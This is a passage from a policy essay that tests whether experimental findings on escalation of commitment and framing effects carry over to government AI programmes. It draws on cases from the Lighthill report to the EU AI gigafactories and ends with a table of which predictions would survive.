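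Uncertainty can justify more spending even when closing a project looks better than finishing it. Suppose the auditor sees a 30% chance that the centre will bring benefits of 1 billion and a 70% chance that it will bring only 200 million. The average is 440 million, so finishing at once would gain 40 million, compared with 80 million from closing. Now suppose a six-month trial costing 50 million would reveal which forecast is right. The government could then finish in the good case, gaining 600 million, and close in the bad case, gaining 80 million. After paying for the trial, it would gain 186 million on average. Ministers would therefore be right to fund the trial, even if critics could truthfully say that they had put another 50 million into a failing project.

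Continued spending is therefore poor evidence of escalation. Better evidence would be officials continuing a programme after their own forecasts supported closing it, or programmes regularly losing support after the people who launched them had left.

### Britain after the Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research, and it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to survey the field. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973), he approved of work on factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he dismissed research aimed at building intelligent robots. The council then cut its support for much of that research.

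The council had paid for AI through grants to separate university groups, so it had no single programme budget to defend. Most of its past investment was in trained researchers and equipment. Donald Michie, who led work on machine intelligence at Edinburgh and wrote one of the published replies to Lighthill, had far more of his reputation at stake than the council did, but he didn't control the money. No change of government prompted the review, as the Conservatives were in office both when the council commissioned the report and when it published it.

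This counts against escalation, but it doesn't show that the council weighed the evidence fairly. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) reports that the council seems to have worried about costs. Drawing on Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), it adds that Lighthill received quite a strong steer about what his report should find. If so, the council may have been looking for a reason to stop. Past spending doesn't prevent funders from abandoning a programme too early.

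### A programme with an end date

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that would reason with logical rules, using many processors at once. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the workforce at around 100 young engineers. The engineers built working machines and software for them, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that there was never much demand for the specialised machines.

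MITI had planned for the project to last ten years. It added an eleventh year for final integration and evaluation, then closed the project in March 1993. A smaller follow-on project moved some of the software to ordinary computers.

MITI had a lot of reputation at stake. It had invited foreign researchers to take part and presented results at international conferences, so everyone in the field could compare the project with its promises. The same party governed Japan throughout, so no incoming government forced MITI to end the project. Its ending is therefore fairly good evidence against the strong claim that officials can't give up a prestigious AI programme they started themselves.

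The ten years before it are harder to interpret. Nobody stopped the project early, although the case for specialised machines was weakening by the late 1980s. Continuing could have been escalation, or it could have been reasonable patience with basic research. *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri et al., 1997) classifies the project as basic research. To tell which it was, we would need to know what MITI expected from the remaining years at each stage, and what it thought it could save by stopping.

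The fixed term probably made the programme easier to end. Legislators in the experiments preferred whichever policy researchers described as the existing one. When a programme has an end date, the existing policy is to stop on that date, so anyone who wanted funding after year ten had to request it.

Supporters of a finished programme can nearly always find benefits that nobody planned. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, argues that the project's main effect outside Japan was to change how governments organised research, for example by bringing companies and universities into contact. That may well be true, but it would be a strange reason for Japanese taxpayers to have funded the project. A review that counts unplanned benefits like this one will rarely find that a programme failed.

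### Strategic Computing

The United States began its own ten-year programme, Strategic Computing, in 1983. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent over $1 billion on it, according to an article in War on the Rocks. *Computer technology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the programme's three military applications: an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

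Naming those applications was partly a sales technique. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, won support in Washington by naming specific products that the research would lead to. Robert Kahn, the computer scientist behind the programme, thought this was nearly futile because nobody could predict how the technology would develop. Cooper's approach brought in funding, but it also let critics judge the programme against the products he had named.

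Both men had left by the end of 1985. In the late 1980s, Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut AI spending and wound down the robotic vehicle project, while the agency put more money into high-performance computing. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) covers the whole decade, and changes of personnel are an important part of its account. The main cuts came from a change of managers rather than of party, since Republicans held the White House from the programme's launch until January 1993.

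The timing of the cuts, after the founders had gone, is ambiguous evidence for escalation. A new manager who never promised that a project would succeed may find it easier to admit that it is failing. But Schwartz also had several more years of results than Cooper did, and different views about which research was promising, either of which could help explain the cuts. The case does show that a large AI programme with military backing could lose its central projects while the money went elsewhere.

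War on the Rocks calls the end of the programme a "collapse". *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, more mildly describes the results as mixed and suggests that it was too early for many of the goals. On that view, the government could stop work on robotic vehicles in the 1980s without giving up on the idea, and fund them again once computers had improved.

### Edinburgh's supercomputer

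In March 2023 the British government promised £900 million for an exascale supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, and for an AI Research Resource to give researchers computing power (Coveney and Highfield, 2024, *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*). That October the Conservative government announced that the £800 million computer would go to Edinburgh. Labour won the election in July 2024 and within weeks shelved the plan, along with a further £500 million for the AI Research Resource.

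The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine, according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. This was about 4% of the planned £800 million, and it came from the university's budget rather than the science department's. The new ministers therefore had little of their own money or reputation invested in the project.

Peter Kyle, the science secretary, denied cutting anything. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports that he told a House of Lords committee the programme "did not exist in the first place", because the Treasury had never allocated money to it. He said he could have taken the money from other parts of his budget, asked the Treasury for it, or carried on acting as though the programme was happening. If he was right, his predecessors had mostly announced the programme rather than started it. The Conservatives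 replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year, but one year's underspend wouldn't have paid for an £800 million machine.

The Herald reports that another £300 million for the AI Research Resource continued because that funding was already in place. This was not necessarily a sunk-cost argument, because the government had already distributed the money and cancelling might not have recovered much of it. Ministers based their decisions on whether the Treasury had allocated the money.

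The change of government clearly mattered. That is consistent with people defending projects they started, but also with a new government wanting to blame its predecessor for the state of the public finances.

In June 2025 the same government reversed its decision and announced up to £750 million for a machine at Edinburgh, in *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. The £31 million was a sunk cost both when ministers shelved the project and when they revived it, so it can't explain the change. The obvious difference is that the Treasury had now found the money. Ministers also argued that the machine would help economic growth, and industry had warned that Britain would lose out to other countries without one.

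The revival also meant reversing a decision that Kyle had defended in Parliament only seven months earlier. An official who stuck with his past decisions to protect his reputation would have resisted this. (Kyle had made the reversal easier for himself by objecting to the missing money and not to the machine.)

Some of what Edinburgh had built did make it a better place for the computer. The site already had a large enough power supply and a computer room that builders could extend, according to the autumn 2026 newsletter of EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre (EPCC, 2026). EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, calls it disappointing that Britain didn't move faster, but notes that researchers have used the delay to adapt many common programs to this kind of machine.

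EPCC opened the competition to supply the computer at the end of July 2026. It expects to name a winner in early 2027 and start the service in the first quarter of 2028. Escalation becomes a real possibility at this stage, because ministers have publicly associated themselves with the project. The chancellor has toured the site, and in September 2026 the minister for AI signed a steel beam there, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). If the bids come in far above expectations, ministers will also have a half-finished building to account for. When they revived the project, they said that the machine's size should represent value for money. Buying a much smaller machine could be a sensible use of that condition or a way to avoid cancelling the project a second time. Only a forecast made before the bids arrived could help us decide which.

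### Europe's gigafactories

On 30 July 2026, the European Union invited bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories, which are data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each, at a total cost of about €30 billion. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that €10 billion is meant to come from public funds and €20 billion from private investors. The EU aims to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology.

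Most of the public money for the EU's AI Gigafactories isn't certain yet. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, which participating countries must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the budget that begins in 2028.

Public bodies also don't pay for construction. Private consortia build the data centres, and the public bodies promise to buy computing time once the centres open. The EU's share of these purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure. If that infrastructure costs €4 billion, the EU would buy at most €680 million of computing time, and member states would contribute at least as much. If the consortium gave up before opening, its investors would lose what they had spent, but the public bodies should owe little or nothing because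 they would have received no computing time.

European leaders have so far given AI gigafactories public endorsement more than money. In September 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe was "massively investing" in gigafactories and called the private sector's response "overwhelming". Thirteen months later, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December.

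That was less serious than it sounds, because companies bidding for large contracts often wait until just before the deadline, which was still three weeks away. In mid-November, Nokia and four other firms announced a joint bid for a site in the Nordic and Baltic region (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Extending a deadline also costs little and may attract better offers. Because so little public money has been spent, the extension is hardly evidence of escalation, and the case as a whole doesn't yet count for or against it.

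#### How officials escalate with other people's money

A minister who cancels a government-funded project has to explain the wasted money. If private investors funded the project, they bear most of the financial loss, but the minister still has to explain a broken promise. A project can therefore have strong political defenders even when the government has spent almost nothing on it.

In such a project, officials might escalate by promising to buy more computing time, relaxing the conditions or giving the investors a tax break, rather than by paying to finish the building. Each of these can be a sensible response to new information, so we would again need to compare the benefits with the remaining public cost.

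Private investors provide some protection, because they have reason to withdraw if customers don't appear. But the public guarantee weakens this. The tender promises operators "exceptional revenue predictability", and the more of their revenue the public guarantees, the less they need to worry about other demand. Once public bodies have signed, the money they are bound to pay is effectively a sunk cost, since cancelling won't save it.

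Officials could also avoid admitting failure by changing what counts as success. The tender allows large global technology companies to be major customers, on the expectation that European demand will grow later. A gigafactory used mainly by American companies might be profitable but do little for European independence. The Commission could guard against this by stating now what share of use should be European by a given year, and what it will do if the share is lower.

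The first real test is the €4 billion for AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU, which is running the competition, said in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) that the EU would choose the winners in early 2027 and that the sites should open within 18 months. The next EU budget starts in January 2028, so governments will probably have to agree on it before any gigafactory has served a customer. They will have very little evidence of demand when they decide, though they will know a lot about what leaders have promised.

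### Counting reviews instead of cases

Five hand-picked cases aren't enough to estimate how often governments escalate. Even if they had been drawn at random from all national AI programmes and none had involved escalation, the true rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. The cases are also far from a random sample. The Lighthill report and Strategic Computing are famous partly because funding fell, and few historians study a mediocre programme that a ministry renews every three years.

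A better study would start from a list of every national AI programme above a certain size, including those that attracted little attention. For each budget review, researchers would record the money already spent, the remaining cost, the forecast benefits, the cost of closing and the value of anything reusable. They would need the forecasts that officials had at the time, preferably from an independent body, because judging decisions by later results would make reasonable but unlucky ones look like mistakes. They would also record whether the minister or manager who approved the programme was still in charge.

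Researchers could then ask whether past spending predicts continuation among programmes with similar prospects. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the continuation rate from 70% to 85%, they would need about 120 reviews of programmes with low past spending and 120 of programmes with high past spending. Few countries have run enough AI programmes, so the researchers would probably have to include other kinds of computing and research projects.

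Even a large sample could be misleading, because programmes that have spent more are usually nearer completion and have survived more reviews. It would help to compare programmes that differ only in the price they happened to pay. For example, if two agencies bought identical chips, one just before a sharp fall in price and the other just after, they would have the same work ahead of them but one would have spent more. If governments more often continued the programmes that had paid the higher price, that would be good evidence that sunk costs were influencing them.

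## Where the step from scenarios to AI policy fails

The experiments have a control group, which real AI programmes lack, but most of them concern invented decisions. Their results apply to AI policy only if they hold outside the conditions in which researchers found them, which methodologists call external validity. To assess it, they ask whether the people, the treatment (such as the wording of a briefing), the outcome and the setting match those in AI policy. Only 11% of the experimental studies that the American Political Science Review published from 2015 to 2019 included a formal analysis of external validity in the main text.

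Researchers who can't use an experiment to predict the size of an effect in a new setting often predict only its direction, which takes weaker assumptions. This mostly fails for framing effects in AI policy, because the direction depends on each official's reference point.

### The people

Sheffer and colleagues tested ordinary legislators, whereas ministers, heads of government and their advisers make most of the important decisions about AI. This doesn't matter if wording affects everyone about equally. If it doesn't, researchers can reweight the sample to look more like the officials they want to know about.

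In the disease problem, the wording shifted choices by more than 40 points among Belgian and Canadian legislators but by only about 15 among Israelis. Counting the three countries equally would lower the average effect only slightly, from 39 points to 34. But no reweighting can show how American senators or Chinese ministers would respond, because the sample doesn't include any.

Differences between the people tested and the people who make AI policy are probably the smallest obstacle to applying the framing results. American local politicians, Dutch councillors and aid officials all responded to wording in the same direction, and Kertzer's comparison suggests that officials and the public usually respond alike to this kind of task. Such differences matter more for how officials read evidence. Danish councillors often misread unwelcome tables but Flemish policy staff seldom did, so a prediction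 that holds for a parliament could fail for the ministry that advises it.

Even a reliable average is weak evidence about how one minister will choose. Suppose the loss wording makes nobody more cautious. Then 41% of legislators would gamble under either wording, since that share gambled under the "saved" wording, and 20% would refuse under either, since that share refused under the "die" wording. The wording would change the choice of the other 39%, so it would probably make no difference to a legislator picked at random. AI policy often depends on one person, such as a president who puts off signing an order, so framing experiments predict it less well than they predict the votes of a large parliament.

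### The treatment

Participants in a framing experiment usually read one short text, whereas an official deciding on AI policy hears arguments for months from people who disagree with each other.

In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) pooled the results of 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium-sized effects on people's political attitudes. By a common convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to a more favourable position than about 69% of it. But the effects were small when people encountered competing frames.

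The meta-analysis is about citizens, and it covers different types of frames, so not all of these effects are biases. Still, it gives reason to doubt that the race argument will prevail through its framing alone, since officials in Washington or London can hardly avoid hearing the safety argument as well.

Real briefings could also influence officials more than the experiments' scenarios do. A minister may hear every week for a year, from colleagues she trusts, that her country is losing its lead, and a paragraph on a screen is a weak substitute for that. She may also hear competing arguments weeks apart instead of side by side, and the one she hears just before the decision may influence her more.

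Participants in the disease problem also read the odds, and the size of the effect depends on those odds. By the square-root rule, a legislator who reads the "saved" wording should gamble only if the chance of success is above about 58%, while one who reads the "die" wording should gamble if it is above about 18%. The wording can change her choice only when the chance is between those two figures. Every participant read that it was about 33%, which is within that range.

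For most decisions about AI, there is no agreed figure to give officials, so they have to guess. If their guesses ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, the wording could change the choices of only about two fifths of them. The rest would already think the gamble clearly good or clearly bad. (This assumes that the wording doesn't affect the guesses themselves. It might, since an adviser who talks about deaths may sound as though he expects them.)

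### The outcome

Most of the experiments measure what officials say they would do. The best evidence on how far such answers can differ from behaviour comes from research on corruption and voting.

In survey experiments, researchers describe a candidate, tell some participants that he is corrupt, and ask whether they would vote for him. In field experiments, they give voters such information about real politicians before an election and then look at the votes. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) combined the results of both kinds. Telling people that a candidate was corrupt reduced his support by about 32 percentage points in the survey experiments and by zero in the field experiments.

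Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, also found no overall effect on voters' behaviour in six coordinated field experiments. They chose their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards. The two meta-analyses aren't fully independent, because they probably include some of the same trials. But Amsalem and Zoizner also found that framing had negligible effects on behaviour.

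Survey answers still carry some information. Incerti points out that the field experiments may have missed a real effect because their treatments were weak or never reached the voters. Suppose a candidate would lose 32 points among voters who read and believed a leaflet about the candidate's corruption, but only one voter in ten did so. The candidate would lose 3.2 points overall, which is easy to mistake for zero. An official is much more likely to read a memo from her own department than a voter is to read a leaflet.

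There is also better evidence that information changes what officials do. Brazilian mayors who learned about an effective policy were more likely to adopt it, and Spanish local governments improved their towns' Wikipedia pages. But officials give up almost nothing by improving a Wikipedia page, while a legislator who backs a law on testing AI models could lose donations and friends in her party, and be blamed if a rival pulls ahead. Incerti thinks the survey effects were so large partly because respondents lose nothing by rejecting a corrupt candidate, while real voters may have to give up a party or policy they like.

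He also suspects that people gave answers that made them look good. Hardly anyone wants to tell a researcher they would vote for a crook. This probably affects the disease problem less, because neither the sure option nor the gamble makes people look better. It probably affects questions about AI catastrophe more. Few officials would say they would ignore a chance of mass death, so surveys are likely to overstate how much they would give up to reduce it.

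Conjoint experiments deal with part of the problem by making participants face trade-offs, though only hypothetical ones. Participants choose between two options that differ in several features, each of which the researchers vary at random. A legislator might compare two AI bills that differ in how long they delay new models, what they cost, whether her party supports them and how much they are expected to reduce accidents. Her answers would show how much delay she would accept for a given gain in safety. Incerti recommends looking at realistic combinations of features instead of the average effect of each one, which is sensible for AI policy too. Responses to a bill with strict testing, no delay and the support of every AI company would reveal very little, because legislators will never vote on such a bill.

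### The setting: groups

Most of the experiments tested people alone, but cabinets, committees and security councils make many AI decisions. Colleagues in these groups might catch each other's mistakes.

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) used three large group experiments on foreign policy to test whether groups are less biased than individuals. They studied three tendencies that can make policy more aggressive: thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it (reactive devaluation), readily seeing harm as deliberate (the intentionality bias), and taking more risks to avoid losses. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether one member had the final say or all members decided together, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones.

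In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, says the results challenge the idea that groups are a panacea. Kertzer adds that deliberation would probably not reduce Vladimir Putin's willingness to take risks after the invasion of Ukraine went worse than he expected. The participants were not officials, and a group formed for an experiment lacks a cabinet's rivalries and long memories. But the results agree with those from the British aid economists, who responded to the wording of the disease problem as much after talking in pairs as before.

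Two of these tendencies could matter for AI in ways the disease problem doesn't capture. An American official might reject a Chinese proposal for prompt notice of AI incidents that she would have accepted from Britain. She might also mistake an intrusion by a malfunctioning Chinese AI agent for an attack that Beijing ordered. Both errors make confrontation more likely, whereas the direction of framing's effect is less clear. Some distrust is reasonable, because a rival is likely to propose terms that suit it. To show bias, researchers would have to give officials the same information about whom the terms favour and vary only who proposed them.

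Voting can make a shared bias worse. Imagine a committee of nine legislators facing the disease problem, who don't discuss it and decide by majority. If each has a 41% chance of choosing the gamble, the chance that at least five do is the sum, for *k* from 5 to 9, of

C(9, *k*) × 0.41^*k* × 0.59^(9 − *k*)

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of nine. This comes to about 29%. If each member has an 80% chance instead, the committee chooses the gamble about 98% of the time. The wording shifts each member by 39 points but shifts the committee by 69.

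| What the members read | Chance that a member gambles | Chance that the committee gambles |
|---|---|---|
| All read "saved" | 41% | 29% |
| All read "die" | 80% | 98% |
| Five read "saved", four read "die" | 41% or 80% | 71% |
| Four read "saved", five read "die" | 41% or 80% | 81% |
| All read both, and the effects cancel | 60% | 73% |

The last row assumes that legislators who read both wordings would end up about halfway between the two groups, whichever wording came first. The committee would still lean towards the gamble, but the drafter's choice of wording would no longer change the outcome. Nobody seems to have tested this assumption on legislators, and it may be too optimistic. Even without it, splitting the wordings among the members limits the drafter's influence to about 10 points, which comes from deciding which wording the fifth member reads.

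(The 41% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is enough to put the 29% anywhere from about 11% to 52%.)

Majority voting magnifies a bias when members are fairly evenly divided but shrinks it when nearly all of them lean the same way. In the loan vignette, 86% of legislators voted for the extension after a small shortfall and 81% after a large one. A committee of nine would approve it 99.6% of the time in the first case and 98.4% in the second, so a five-point difference among members shrinks to about one point.

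The calculation also assumes that members decide independently. If a party leader decides and the other eight follow, the committee is no more sensitive to wording than the leader is, and the shift falls back to 39 points. Real committees fall somewhere between these two cases. When members vote with their party on AI, the briefing that the party leaders read matters most.

### Features of AI policy that the experiments leave out

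Unlike the disease in the Health Committee's vote, a rival country reacts to AI policy. If loss wording led one government to speed up AI development, its rival might speed up too, and the fear of falling behind would then look justified, so a small bias could have large effects. A rival could also reduce the effect of a bias, for example by making a credible offer to slow down, although officials might dismiss the offer because it came from a rival (reactive devaluation).

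The vignettes also leave out lobbyists, who can present the choice to officials in the frame that suits them. If companies and safety groups had equal access to officials, their lobbying would resemble the experiments with competing frames, in which framing effects are small. But British ministers meet industry about AI far more often than they meet anyone else, which makes them closer to participants who read only one text. On the other hand, a company's offer to build a data centre in a minister's constituency may matter so much more than any wording that framing hardly affects her decision.

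Officials also have expert staff, who can do the sums that participants have to do in their heads. Staff are likely to reduce misreading of evidence, given how well the Flemish officials did. They are less likely to remove framing effects, because the aid officials were susceptible to them. *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) examines how the balance of experience between leaders and advisers affects decisions in war, and notes that experience can have both good and bad psychological effects. On AI, advisers often have far more experience than the leaders they serve. A minister who can't judge a claim about biological risk has to rely on an adviser who can, so the adviser's overconfidence may matter more than her own.

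Capabilities can change between the briefing and the decision. In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) uses "temporal validity" to mean whether a finding still holds at a later time, and argues that social scientists can make large errors when what they study changes quickly. Munger had the internet in mind, but the argument applies at least as well to AI. If a legislator reads in March that no available model can break into a bank, and several can by the time of the vote in September, the wording of the March briefing should matter very little.

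Some of the experimental findings will go out of date faster than others. The wording of the disease problem affected students' choices around 1980 and legislators' choices in 2014, so that effect seems durable. State legislators' views on AI in 2021, before ChatGPT, are a much weaker guide to their views now. Findings about how people process a choice are therefore safer to apply to AI than findings about which AI messages interest them.

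Officials setting AI policy usually have more than the two options that most of the experiments offer. The American order on testing new models went from a 90-day review period to a 30-day one, and officials could have picked any number in between. Suppose that loss wording makes every member of a committee want a review five days shorter than she otherwise would, and that the committee adopts its middle member's preference. The committee's review is then also five days shorter. There is no jump from 29% to 98%, because members don't have to switch from one option to the other. Officials can also combine policies, such as fast development with strict testing of the few most dangerous models, or put off the decision until they know more.

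Finally, in many areas of policy, experience would gradually correct a bias that officials show in a one-off vignette. Catastrophes are too rare for officials to learn from them in this way, so their real decisions about catastrophic AI risk may be no better than their decisions in experiments.

### First impressions and emergencies

Someone who trusts the experiments more could reply that all this analysis comes after an official has already formed an intuition. If a minister's first reaction to a warning is that the risk is about 1%, she may raise her estimate to only 2% when later evidence justifies 20%, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Her staff may make it worse by looking for arguments that support what she seems to want. When there is no time for analysis, she has only her intuition to rely on.

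The argument about anchoring is plausible but hard to test against the record. The final review period in the American order was a third of the 90 days that earlier drafts proposed, so officials moved well away from the first number. That number may still have had an effect, because officials who had never seen it might have settled on no review at all. Knowing that first impressions last also doesn't help us predict which way a minister will lean if we don't know whether the minister first heard about China or about biological weapons.

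The argument about time pressure is stronger. In an emergency, a few people may have to choose between two options after one short briefing, which resembles the disease problem much more than a year of work on an AI bill does. Governments have already made some AI decisions very quickly, and some British MPs want ministers to have the power to shut down data centres or models in an emergency.

Suppose a minister has that power, and a model running in a large data centre starts behaving dangerously. Shutting it down would certainly disrupt hospitals and banks. If she leaves it running, the engineers may fix the problem without any disruption, or the damage may become much worse. Here we can reasonably guess her reference point, because services were working normally an hour ago and she will probably measure losses from that. Shutting down is then a sure loss and waiting is a gamble. The experiments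 predict that she will be more willing to wait if her briefing describes the services a shutdown would interrupt than if it describes the services that would keep running.

Results from the disease problem apply here about as well as they ever will to AI, but the inference is still shaky. Nobody would have given the minister reliable odds. If she thinks waiting carries a 1% chance of a huge disaster, she may give that chance too much weight and shut the system down at once. If the engineers are nearly certain they can fix the model, or that they can't, the wording shouldn't matter. The reply therefore justifies taking framing more seriously in emergencies than in ordinary legislation, but it doesn't justify a confident prediction in either.

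### Which predictions would survive

Overestimating a bias wastes some effort on correcting it, but getting its direction wrong makes officials' judgments worse. For example, a manager who expects overconfidence might tell analysts to move their forecasts closer to 50%. If the analysts are underconfident, as the Canadian ones were, this will make their forecasts less accurate.

| Effect | What it predicts for AI | Weakest step | If that step fails, the prediction would |
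|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence framing | Loss wording makes officials readier to gamble | Knowing which AI policy an official sees as the gamble | Reverse, as a prediction about racing or caution |
| Emphasis framing | Officials favour whichever argument their briefing stresses | From one text to months of competing arguments | Shrink |
| Preference for the status quo | Officials keep whatever AI rules they already have | From a stable economy to fast-changing technology | Shrink |
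| Escalation of commitment | Officials keep funding failing AI programmes | Showing that officials do this at all, since the vignettes also changed future costs or benefits | Shrink, perhaps to nothing |
| Motivated reasoning | Officials misread unwelcome evidence about AI | From a table with one right answer to ambiguous evidence | Enlarge, if officials already have firm views |
| Reactive devaluation | Officials underrate a rival's proposals for limits on AI | Separating bias from reasonable distrust | Shrink |
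| Overconfidence | Officials are too sure of their estimates of AI risk | From quick answers to written assessments that managers review | Reverse |
| Overweighting of small chances | Officials overreact to a stated 1% risk | From reading a number once to years without a disaster | Reverse |
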